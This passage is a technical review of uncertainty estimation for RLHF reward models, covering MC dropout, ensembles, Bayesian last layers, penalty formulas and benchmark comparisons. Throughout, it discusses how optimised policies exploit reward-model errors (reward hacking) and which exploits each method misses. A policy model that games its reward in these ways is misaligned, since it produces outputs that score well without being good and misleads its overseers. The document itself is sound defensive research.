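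Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, conceded that a fixed dropout rate is a "degeneracy" for estimating uncertainty. A network with a fixed rate can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data. They therefore learn the rate, p, along with the weights. The KL term in the Bayesian objective then includes the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The objective favours higher entropy, with a weight proportional to the size of the layer divided by the number of training examples. With little data, this pushes the rate towards 0.5. As data accumulate, the ordinary loss dominates and pushes the rate towards zero. Gradients can't pass through masks that are exactly 0 or 1, so concrete dropout replaces them with values in between that vary smoothly with p.

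This answers Osband's objection in principle. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity. In practice the rate falls slowly. Gal and colleagues trained networks on datasets of 10 to 10,000 noisy points along a straight line. The learned rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4. In a similar experiment in *Deep Insights*, the rates ended between 0.1 and 0.2, and the plotted epistemic standard deviation stayed between roughly 0.6 and 1.1. For a straight line, a thousand times more data should reduce that standard deviation about thirtyfold. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that concrete dropout improves the approximation, but note that it does not guarantee how fast the spread will shrink or how close it will be to the exact answer.

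The objective can also select a bad dropout rate. In one setting in *Deep Insights*, a network with a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than one without dropout, even though it predicted new data worse. Gal suggests, as one possible explanation, that the rate may be part of the model's definition, in which case this objective is unsuitable for choosing it.

Even a well-chosen dropout rate would not solve the problem of the contracts, because concrete dropout learns one rate per layer and applies it to every response. Lowering that rate narrows the spread for both factual answers and contracts.

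### Is MC dropout Bayesian at all?

Later papers questioned the derivation itself. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found that its central quantity, the KL divergence between q and the posterior, is undefined. The dropout distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, one for each mask, while a posterior with a smooth density gives any finite set zero probability. Gal and Ghahramani had worked around this by replacing the points with very narrow Gaussians, or by noting that computers store only finitely many numbers. Hron and colleagues proved that both workarounds lead to the same well-defined limit, which they call the Quasi-KL divergence. The paper, which Ghahramani co-wrote, therefore repairs the derivation as well as criticising it. Dropout training still minimises a sensible quantity, but that quantity is not the standard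 KL divergence from the posterior.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, went further and concluded that the method is "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with ten weights to noisy data from a known curve. Ten weights allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, each giving a candidate curve, and none of these was the true curve. The candidates were also spread out in a pattern unrelated to the data, because once training has fixed the full set of weights, every other candidate comes from setting some of those weights to zero.

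The objection that the true curve has zero probability is weaker than it sounds, because a deep ensemble of five networks also gives zero probability to everything except those five and could still detect errors well. The second objection is stronger. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest treating the masks as part of the model, with a prior that drops each weight with probability p. Bayesian inference would then update the probability of each mask, so masks that fit the preference data poorly would count for less. MC dropout instead draws every mask from the prior, as if there were no data. A mask that removes the features for detecting nonsense therefore affects the spread as much as one that leaves them intact.

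The spread could still be a useful warning, because a quantity with a faulty derivation can correlate with error. But the derivation can't serve as evidence that the spread is useful, and even a sound approximation to the posterior may not correlate with error if the model is badly specified.

### Masks on a network trained without them

All of the arguments in favour depend on the network having been trained with dropout, and most large language models weren't. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters at various dropout rates, for a single pass over the data, and found that the models did better without dropout at language modelling, grammar, question answering and natural-language inference. Developers are unlikely to bring dropout back to get uncertainty estimates.

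Masking a network that was trained without dropout still gives a spread of rewards. But training never tested the masked versions against the data, so there is no reason to regard them as plausible alternative reward models. They are copies of one reward model with some units removed, and their disagreement measures how sensitive that model is to the removal. Training also no longer reduces the spread on familiar responses, which was the main reason to expect a larger spread on unfamiliar ones.

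Networks seem to learn to tolerate missing parts mostly by training with parts missing. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) studies layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random during pretraining. The average dropout rate during training predicted how well a language model tolerated skipped layers after training.

Some evidence favours late masks. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) compared them with ordinary MC dropout on regression problems, including counting people in photographs of crowds, and found them competitive only after suitable rescaling of the uncertainty. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) instead adjusts the dropout rate after training, choosing the rate that makes the correct labels most probable. Reward models have no correct scores to calibrate against, but a developer could choose the rate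 or scale that makes held-out preferences most probable. This would set the average spread on familiar pairs, but it wouldn't show whether the spread grows on the responses that an optimised policy writes.

Caiado and Hahsler (2026) ran the most direct recent test on language models in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*. They fine-tuned 19 small models, with at most 355 million parameters, on 800 true-or-false questions and scored each test question under 100 dropout masks. At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 lost accuracy. The worst affected, a version of RoBERTa already specialised in question answering, fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. If dropout reduced a reward model's accuracy this much, the spread of its scores would be close to meaningless.

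The typical loss was much smaller. The fifth-largest was 4.4 percentage points, and average accuracy on factual questions fell from 80.4% to 79.2%. At a dropout rate of 0.6, it fell to 53.3%. Caiado and Hahsler also report that masks barely reduced accuracy on reasoning questions, but that accuracy was about 50% without masks, so it had little room to fall. They don't separate models pretrained with dropout from those pretrained without it, or measure whether the spread was larger on wrong answers. Their results support checking, before using the spread, that the masked reward model still ranks held-out pairs about as well as the unmasked one.

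A developer can also add dropout to part of a pretrained network and then train that part with it. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) fine-tunes the router, the component that selects which of several subnetworks processes each token, with dropout and weight decay so that the Bayesian interpretation applies to it. A developer could do the same for a reward model by training the scoring layer with dropout on its inputs. This would take little compute and avoid damaged copies, but the spread would then follow the linear formula, with all its blind spots.

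### The cost of K masks

If dropout is used throughout the network, K masks take K full passes. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so they need not take longer than one, but they still require K times as much computation. Ten masks gave them a reasonable estimate of the spread, though a standard deviation estimated from ten normally distributed scores is typically off by about 24%, compared with 7% for a hundred.

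If dropout is applied only before the scoring layer, the network computes the features once and applies K masks to them. In a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 final features, one pass takes roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, while each extra mask takes about 4,096 per response. If the scoring layer is linear, sampling is unnecessary because the formula gives the exact variance from a single pass.

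Dropout can also start partway up the network. If the masks begin an eighth of the way from the top, the lower seven eighths need to run only once, and ten masks take the compute of about 2.1 full passes instead of 10. The DPO version in *RewardUQ* needs more compute than the late position of its masks suggests, because the final layer has to compute probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every token, and the method fine-tunes the full model. *RewardUQ* tested it only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of its computational requirements.

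Deep masks would add a noticeable but manageable amount of compute to reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward model is as large as the policy, and an update takes as much compute as three forward passes. Training then takes the equivalent of six forward passes per token: one to generate it, one to compute the KL penalty, three to update the policy and one to score it. Running ten masked passes on every response would raise the total to 16, while running them on a random 5% of responses would raise it to 6.5.

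## How ensembles and Bayesian last layers measure uncertainty

MC dropout compares copies of a model that all come from a single set of trained weights. A deep ensemble compares models from several training runs, and a Bayesian last layer calculates how tightly the preference data constrain each weight in the scoring layer. *RewardUQ* reports that ensembles are the most common choice in work on reward models.

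### Training several reward models

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The method trains several networks (they recommend five) on the full training set, each with different random initial weights and a different shuffling of the data, and averages their predictions. The idea came partly from MC dropout. They found it more plausible to interpret MC dropout as averaging over networks that share weights than as Bayesian inference, which led them to try averaging networks that don't share weights.

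In their regression experiments, each network m outputs a prediction μₘ and an estimate of the label noise σₘ². The variance of the whole ensemble is then

(average of σₘ²) + (variance of μₘ across the networks).

A reward model normally outputs only a score, so a reward ensemble measures uncertainty only by how much its members' scores disagree. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that disagreement alone was a worse measure of uncertainty than disagreement combined with a learned estimate of the noise. This matters less for reward models, since the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for label noise.

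### Where the disagreement comes from

Five reward models built on the same pretrained language model tend to end up more alike than five networks that start from entirely random weights, because the reward models start out identical except for the small scoring layer. Changing the fine-tuning seed changes only that layer's starting weights and the order of the training pairs.

To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At 770 million parameters, for instance, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining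 runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often and scored each other's top choices higher, which suggests that they share errors. Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models to get a better uncertainty estimate.

The networks in an ensemble can also differ in their training data. In bagging, each network trains on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse. Osband and colleagues point out that resampling also provides no uncertainty beyond what is in the observed data, a drawback that matters more for reward exploitation. If no training pair contains an invented citation, no resample contains one either, so bagging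 gives no reason to expect the reward models to disagree about invented citations.

Ensemble members can share most of the network to reduce compute. *RewardUQ* includes one ensemble that trains several small heads on top of a frozen language model, and another that gives each member its own LoRA adapter and scoring layer. Heads trained on the same features and labels would tend to converge, so the training loss penalizes each head's squared distance from its random starting weights. The preference data outweigh this penalty for the weights they determine well, so the heads agree on those, while each head's other weights stay close to their starting values.

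This is close to exact Bayesian inference in a simple case. Osband and colleagues proved that for a linear model with Gaussian noise, adding fresh noise to the labels, drawing random weights from the prior, and fitting the model with a penalty for moving away from those weights produces a sample from the posterior, so an ensemble of such fits is a set of posterior samples. The heads in *RewardUQ* are small nonlinear networks trained without added label noise, so the result is only a loose justification for them.

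### Centring the scores

Preference data leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, so two reward models can agree completely about preferences and still give very different scores. Suppose one scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. Both score the first answer one point higher, but the standard deviation of the two scores is about 3.5 for each answer. An uncertainty penalty would penalize every response to this prompt for a disagreement that doesn't affect which one is better. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the minimum and the median become meaningless too, since they depend on which reward model happened to have the lowest constant.

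Their remedy is the training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses it for its ensembles and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. However, it may leave some offset on new prompts. When several responses to a prompt are available, as in best-of-n or GRPO, subtracting each reward model's average score for that prompt before comparing the models' scores removes the offset exactly. Afrin and Shihab (2026) similarly note in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that putting all members on a common scale across the whole dataset does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, and that these offsets inflate the measured disagreement.

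### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab also show exactly what disagreement leaves out. Write each member's error on a response as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J members and uⱼ belongs to member j alone, and assume that these parts are independent. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

Disagreement does not depend on c, the error all members share, so a more accurate ensemble can give a stronger warning signal. For five members with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.5, where u is each member's own error, the error of their average has a variance of 1.1 and the expected disagreement is 0.4. With Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 4, the error variance falls to 0.8, but the expected disagreement is eight times as high, at 3.2.

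Detecting an error that every member shares requires outside information, such as a human label, or an assumption about how errors behave. Adding some amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores alone, however they are combined, therefore cannot distinguish a good response from one that every member overrates. This holds wherever the scores come from, including dropout masks and posterior samples.

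Adding members to an ensemble doesn't correct errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the true quality of a policy trained on the average of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n. It also shows that if the models share a bias, the policy converges instead to the one that is best for the biased reward.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) question whether disagreement among large networks reflects a lack of data. They studied random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns, with more features than training examples. An infinite ensemble of these models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and the variance across members equals the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the wide model's.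 The variance therefore measures how much extra capacity would change the prediction. In a reward ensemble, this could still help identify responses that a larger reward model would score differently, but not errors that a larger model would also learn from the same pairs. It is unclear how much of this theory applies to reward models, which are fine-tuned language models.

### The Bayesian last layer

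A Bayesian last layer needs only one reward model. In vector notation, its linear score is r = wᵀz, with features z and weights w. The method treats the features as fixed and puts a probability distribution over the weights. Combining a Gaussian prior with the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives no simple formula for the posterior, so researchers use the Laplace approximation:

1. Train the scoring layer with weight decay, which finds the weights where the posterior is highest.
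2. Calculate how sharply the log posterior curves at that point. For a pair with feature difference u = z⁺ − z⁻ (chosen minus rejected) and score gap m = wᵀu, the second derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). Summing over the pairs and adding the prior gives

   H = Σ σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) · uuᵀ + τI,

   where τ is the precision of the prior (one divided by its variance) and I is the identity matrix.
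3. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance H⁻¹.
4. Read off the uncertainty. The score is linear in the weights, so it is Gaussian too, with mean wᵀz and standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

If the feature differences don't overlap, H is diagonal, and each entry adds up how much the training pairs differed on one feature. More pairs make the entry larger and the standard deviation smaller. A fixed dropout rate lacks this dependence on data. In the earlier example, a reward model was trained on 50,000 answers to factual questions and 50 legal contracts. Suppose each kind of text has its own feature, every pair differs by 1 on that feature and counts equally, and τ = 1. The standard deviation is then 1/√50,001 ≈ 0.004 for a factual answer and 1/√51 ≈ 0.14 for a contract, about 31 times as large.

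The full formula gives less weight to pairs with larger score gaps. A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0.25 in H, while a pair with a gap of 5 has a weight of 0.007, because a label that the reward model could predict with 99% confidence adds little information. *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out. They change whenever w changes, so active learning would require recomputing the whole sum after every round. Without them, H is too large and the uncertainty too small. A uniform error would be harmless, but this one is largest for features that make comparisons easy. If all the pairs in a direction have gaps of 5, that direction counts about 150 times too much, which makes its standard deviation about 12 times too small.

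A Bayesian last layer can be added to a reward model that has already been trained. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this for a scoring head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, without changing how the reward model is trained. For a head with 4,096 features, the matrix H has about 17 million entries. Once H has been inverted, each uncertainty estimate takes about 17 million multiplications, a negligible number next to the billions per token in the forward pass.

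### Feature differences or whole features

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the same square root with a different matrix:

M = τI + Σ zzᵀ,

where the sum includes the features of both responses in every pair, rather than their difference. The two matrices disagree about features that the responses in a pair share. Imagine 1,000 training pairs in which both responses are written in English, and a feature that is 1 for English text. The difference is 0 in every pair, so with τ = 1 the entry in H stays at 1 and the standard deviation for this feature is 1. The entry in M is 2,001, for a standard deviation of 0.02.

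H describes more accurately what the preference data can determine, since labels on these pairs contain no information about how much people value English. M describes which features were present in the training text. If the policy starts to mix languages, the uncertainty computed from H is correctly large, while the uncertainty computed from M may not be. When all responses to a prompt are in English, an error in the weight on English shifts their scores together, so uncertainty about that weight doesn't matter. Using H well therefore means applying it to differences at scoring time too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a group of responses to the same prompt. If z̄ is the group's average feature vector, the advantage of a response is wᵀ(z − z̄), and its standard deviation is √((z − z̄)ᵀH⁻¹(z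 − z̄)). The ratio of the two determines the posterior probability that the advantage has the wrong sign, in which case training would encourage a response it should discourage.

Zhang and colleagues support their version with a theorem. With probability 1 − δ,

|true reward − estimated reward| ≤ b · √(zᵀM⁻¹z) + constant,

where b depends on the data and on δ. The theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel, a matrix describing how training on one example changes the output for another, is positive definite. In that limit, the true reward is a linear function of the features plus a bounded remainder. The remainder covers any errors in the features themselves, and the theorem puts it into a constant that is the same for every response. In a real network, errors in the features are probably larger for strange responses than for ordinary ones, which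 is exactly the variation that a warning signal should pick up. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that similar ones have worked in research on fine-tuning language models.

The proof also looks weak for features that both responses share. It borrows a bound for models in which each label depends on one feature vector, but a preference label depends only on the difference between two. If a feature always has the same value in both responses, no number of pairs can correct a wrong weight on it, so the bound can hold for that weight only if b grows with the dataset. In practice, Zhang and colleagues tune b², trying values from 1 to 15.

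Both matrices require the features of the reward model's training data. Ono and colleagues point out that developers who use someone else's reward model often don't have these data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead uses the covariance of features from the policy before reinforcement learning, and subtracts a reference vector from z first. The square root is then a distance from the policy's ordinary output. All the versions similarly measure how far a response lies from some reference data in feature space, regardless of whether the response is good or bad.

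### What a fixed feature extractor misses

A Bayesian last layer can only flag an unfamiliar input if its features differ from those of familiar inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a trained network can map both kinds of input to the same features, so that any method using those features assigns low uncertainty to both. Training encourages this because predicting labels only requires the network to keep information that helps with that task. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that feature collapse makes it impossible to detect out-of-distribution inputs from high-level features. A reward model that has learned to recognise a confident tone and tidy paragraphs may map nonsense written in that style to the same features as a good answer.

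Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about the features. They argue that pretraining on enormous amounts of text gives a language model general features, whereas the scoring weights come only from the preference data and are more likely to be wrong. They cite work in which retraining just the last layer made networks much less reliant on spurious correlations. This is good evidence that useful information often survives to the last layer, but it doesn't show that information about every exploit does, and policy optimization searches for the exploits that the last layer misses.

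Laplace-LoRA, Yang and colleagues' method, extends the approximation to weights throughout the network by fitting a Gaussian to the LoRA adapter weights after ordinary training. The score is not linear in these weights, so the method linearizes it around their trained values. The variance of the score is then gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is their posterior covariance. In the last layer, the gradient with respect to w is z, so the earlier formula is a special case.

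Two responses with identical last-layer features can have different gradients in earlier layers, so Laplace-LoRA may detect nonsense whose last-layer features match those of a good answer. Ono and colleagues prove that, to first order, the sign of an advantage looks at least as robust when only the scoring layer can change as when all the weights can. But Laplace-LoRA still treats the pretrained weights as certain. It also needs a gradient for every response, and with millions of adapter weights, the full covariance matrix would be far too large to store and needs further approximation.

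Yang and colleagues also combine the method with an ensemble. They average the scores and divide the sum of the n variances by n², assuming the members are independent. This formula omits the disagreement between members. If two reward models score a response 0 and 10, each with a variance of 1, it gives a variance of 0.5. The formula of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gives 1 + 25 = 26, which is a much better measure of how far to trust the average score of 5.

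### One example for three methods

Suppose a scoring layer has two features with weights (2, 0.3). The first feature is common in the training data. The second never occurs there, so no training pair changed its weight. That weight is left over from the random starting values because weight decay had too little time to remove it. Let H be a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. With τ = 1 and all pairs weighted equally, H corresponds to 99 pairs that differ by 1 on the first feature and none that differ on the second.

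The linear formula in the previous section gives a standard deviation of √[(2²z₁² + 0.3²z₂²)/9] for dropout at a rate of 0.1. For the Bayesian last layer, the standard deviation is √(z₁²/100 + z₂²). The ensemble has five linear heads. The data have brought their first weights close together, at 1.90, 1.95, 2.00, 2.05 and 2.10. Their second weights are still at their starting values, which are either the same for every head (0.3) or different (0.3, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5).

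| Answer | Features | Score | Dropout | Bayesian last layer | Heads with the same start | Heads with different starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Exploits an unseen feature | (1, 5) | 3.5 | 0.83 | 5.0 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| Exaggerates a known feature | (5, 0) | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

(The last five columns give the score from the single scoring layer and then the standard deviation under each method.)

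Dropout barely distinguishes the answer with the unseen feature from the familiar one, because the weight on that feature is small and removing it changes little. The Bayesian last layer gives this answer fifty times the uncertainty of the familiar one, because the data don't constrain that feature's weight.

The ensemble's result depends entirely on the heads' starting weights. If all five heads start with the same second weight, each adds 1.5 points for the unseen feature, and their scores agree as closely as they do on the familiar answer. With different starting weights, their scores for the answer with the unseen feature range from −0.05 to 4.6. If the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, matching the prior, the ensemble's standard deviation would be close to the Bayesian value of 5.0. A developer who copies one initial head five times and changes only the order of the training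 data therefore gets no warning about features missing from that data.

The exaggerated answer reverses the ranking of the methods. Dropout gives it by far the largest spread, since the whole score of 10 comes from one feature. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble both give it a fairly small spread, because the pairs have determined the first weight precisely. That small spread is justified if people like an answer five times as much when it has five times as much of the feature. If their liking levels off, as with length in Gao and colleagues' example, the score is much too high. H does not reflect this error, because the calculation assumes that the true reward is linear in the features.

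Each method misses an exploit that another one catches. If the network maps a nonsensical answer to the features (1, 0), all of them miss it, because its values in every column match those of the familiar answer. Dropout and the Bayesian last layer use features from the same forward pass, so a developer could compute both with almost no extra computation and send a response for review if either value is unusually high.

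### From a spread to a penalty

Researchers have combined the scores of an ensemble by taking the mean, by taking the minimum, and by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution of plausible rewards with a worse one, but who has to pay β times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The worst case, including this payment, is

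r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the plausible rewards. They set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, although the two could differ.

When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest plausible reward. If the rewards have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

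r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 4 and two score it 0. The mean is 3.2. The exact formula gives 3.06 for β = 10, 1.54 for β = 1 and 0.40 for β = 0.25. The normal version gives 3.06, 1.78 and −2.49 for the same values of β. The last value is lower than any model's score, so the variance penalty can be far too large when β is small and the scores are not normally distributed.

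Subtracting uncertainty from the reward is a choice made to protect against a reward model that the policy will exploit. It doesn't follow from Bayesian reasoning. Hahami and colleagues show that averaging over the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the reward.

With β = 0.5, the penalty equals the variance. In the worked example, dropout gives penalized rewards of 1.6 for the familiar answer, 2.8 for the one with the unseen feature and −1.1 for the exaggerated one. The Bayesian last layer gives 2.0, −21.5 and 9.8. Dropout therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate but still favors the unseen feature, while the Bayesian last layer penalizes the unseen feature heavily but still favors exaggeration. If the penalty were one standard deviation, exaggerating would still raise the reward under dropout. The variance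 penalty prevents this because variance grows with the square of the exaggeration.

The formula fixes how heavily the variance is penalized, so it works only if the variance is on the right scale. With β = 0.05, the default in Hugging Face's PPO trainer, the penalty is ten times the variance. Under dropout, the familiar answer's score of 2 would fall by 4.4 points, and a different dropout rate would change that amount. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficient makes calibration essential, and suggest that developers who tune the coefficient freely may be compensating for a badly scaled variance.

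A small ensemble adds random error to the variance estimate. The typical relative error of a variance estimated from K normally distributed scores is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members, as Hahami and colleagues note, and 47% for ten. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours responses whose penalty happens to be too small. With five members, the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance for about 1.8% of responses, so among 1,000 best-of-n samples, around 18 would avoid nearly all of the penalty by chance. The Bayesian formulas avoid this sampling error because they give the variance directly, but the model they assume may be wrong.

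## Tests on fixed data: does the uncertainty track the error?

The formulas show which errors each method should miss, but not how often such errors occur in real text. Researchers can check this by measuring whether a reward model makes more mistakes where its uncertainty is high, using pairs it was not trained on. This doesn't require training a policy, so it is practical to compare many methods and starting models. *RewardUQ* does this for dropout, ensembles and a Bayesian last layer.

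### Four methods on the same pairs

The comparison covers four designs:

- MC dropout, with 20 random masks just before the output layer of a language model trained with DPO.
- An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model, each with two layers of 128 units.
- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters.
- A Bayesian linear head on a frozen language model.

Every design gives each response a score and a standard deviation. The interval around the score extends two standard deviations on either side for dropout and the small heads, and half a standard deviation for the Bayesian head.

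Part of the experiment compares starting models. Some runs began from Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others began from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The runs with dropout and the LoRA ensemble used models of up to 4 billion parameters.

The training data came from three public collections: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork's preference data (77,000) and the data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). The final test was RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

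A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two responses don't overlap. Each pair then falls into one of four groups, since the reward model can rank it correctly or wrongly, and with or without confidence. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that the model ranks correctly with confidence, and the confident-false rate is the share that it ranks wrongly with confidence. A ranking score combines them:

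score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong rankings, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. Suppose a reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and is confident about 480 of those and 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its score is 480/840 − 40/360 = 0.46.

*RewardUQ* also measures calibration, meaning whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model predicts a 0.8 probability that people prefer the first response in a group of pairs, and they prefer it in 70% of them, the calibration error for that group is 0.1. The expected calibration error averages this over all groups, weighted by size. A second measure compares the observed frequency with the ends of the probability intervals, and counts an error only when the frequency falls outside the interval. A model that gave every pair an interval from 0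 to 1 would therefore have zero error on this measure.

### The starting model mattered most

The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the 20 small heads scored higher when both were trained on UltraFeedback.

The choice of starting model made a larger difference. The Bayesian head and the small heads use only features from a frozen language model, and they did much better with features from a Skywork reward model than from generic Qwen 3. With generic Qwen 3, both ranked below dropout and the LoRA ensemble. *RewardUQ* attributes this to dropout and the LoRA ensemble also training the language model, which makes them less dependent on its initial features.

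Dropout's lead over the Bayesian head in that setting is therefore weak evidence for dropout, because the dropout model had learned about preferences throughout its layers, while the Bayesian model had learned about them only in its last layer. The Skywork runs, where the Bayesian head usually did best, are closer to the situation of a developer who already has a trained reward model and wants an uncertainty estimate.

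The ranking score improved with model size, but by diminishing amounts. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off, but confident errors declined more slowly than confident correct answers increased. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing gains to overconfidence in larger models. The smallest models tended to be underconfident, with most of their predicted probabilities close to 0.5.

The methods differed little in calibration. For Qwen 3 at 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1 and an interval error below 0.01. The clearest failure was the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model, where its interval error rose sharply.

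### What the ranking score rewards

A high ranking score doesn't necessarily mean the uncertainty estimate is good. If a reward model is right on 80% of pairs and reports no uncertainty, every prediction counts as confident, and the score is 800/840 − 200/360 = 0.40. Suppose the model instead had intervals that left 70% of the correct rankings confident but only 50% of the wrong ones. These intervals would contain useful information, because the model would be wrong on 29% of the uncertain pairs and 15% of the confident ones. Yet the score would fall slightly, to 0.39.

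Accuracy also has a large effect on the score. With no uncertainty estimate, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% lifts the score from 0.40 to 0.62. The Skywork starting models improved accuracy as well as the confident-true rate, so part of their advantage is probably unrelated to uncertainty. *RewardUQ* describes its score as involving trade-offs, and uses the factor 0.2 as a compromise between rewarding accuracy and rewarding well-placed confidence.

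Another problem is that the definition of confidence depends on the gap between the two scores as well as on the uncertainty. If a method gave every response the same standard deviation of 0.5, each interval would extend one point either way, and predictions would count as confident whenever the gap exceeded 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response a 0.88 probability of being preferred, so confident predictions would be right more often than others. The method would get a respectable ranking score even though its uncertainty estimate is the same for every response. A warning signal has to add information to the reward scores, and this test can't isolate that contribution.

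### An unusual kind of dropout

The dropout model in this comparison also differs from the models in which training libraries switch dropout off. Its reward is a multiple of DPO's log probability ratio rather than the output of a scoring layer.

That logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the spread probably grows with the length of the response. The multiple that worked best in all six dropout models was 0.01. At that value, a mask that shifts every token's log probability by 0.1 in the same direction moves the score of a 50-token answer by 0.05 and that of a 500-token answer by 0.5. If the shifts are independent across tokens, the longer answer's spread is still about three times as large. A penalty on this spread might restrain a policy that pads its answers, but only because long answers look uncertain regardless of their quality. A reward model with an ordinary scoring layer does not compute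 its score as a sum over tokens.

The dropout rate may also have been too low. *RewardUQ* tried rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and four of the six models did best at 0.1, the highest. It applied dropout only immediately before the output layer, so the results don't show what dropout in deeper layers would do, although the theory gives more reason to expect a useful signal there.

This study does not establish whether dropout in reward models is useful. Its result for the Bayesian head is more informative, because developers can attach the same kind of head to an ordinary reward model.

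### How closely disagreement follows error

Gleave and Irving (2022) measured the relation between uncertainty and error more directly in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They built ensembles of reward models from a single pretrained language model. They gave each member a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on that member's own random half of the comparisons, with double weight. The models judged summaries of Reddit posts and were small by today's standards, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

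Human labels are noisy, which makes a reward model's error hard to measure. To get around this, Gleave and Irving trained an oracle reward model on the full set of human comparisons. They drew new labels at random from the oracle's predicted probabilities and trained the ensembles on a subset of the relabeled data. The oracle's predictions were therefore the true label probabilities for each pair, including the label noise. They defined a model's error on a pair as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and its uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities.

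The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was at most 0.36. A value of 1 means that ranking the pairs by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

If uncertainty and error behave like two normal variables with a correlation of 0.36, a developer who can review only 2% of cases would catch about 11% of the worst 2% of errors by choosing the most uncertain cases. That is more than five times as many as a random sample of the same size would catch, but it would still miss nearly nine in ten.

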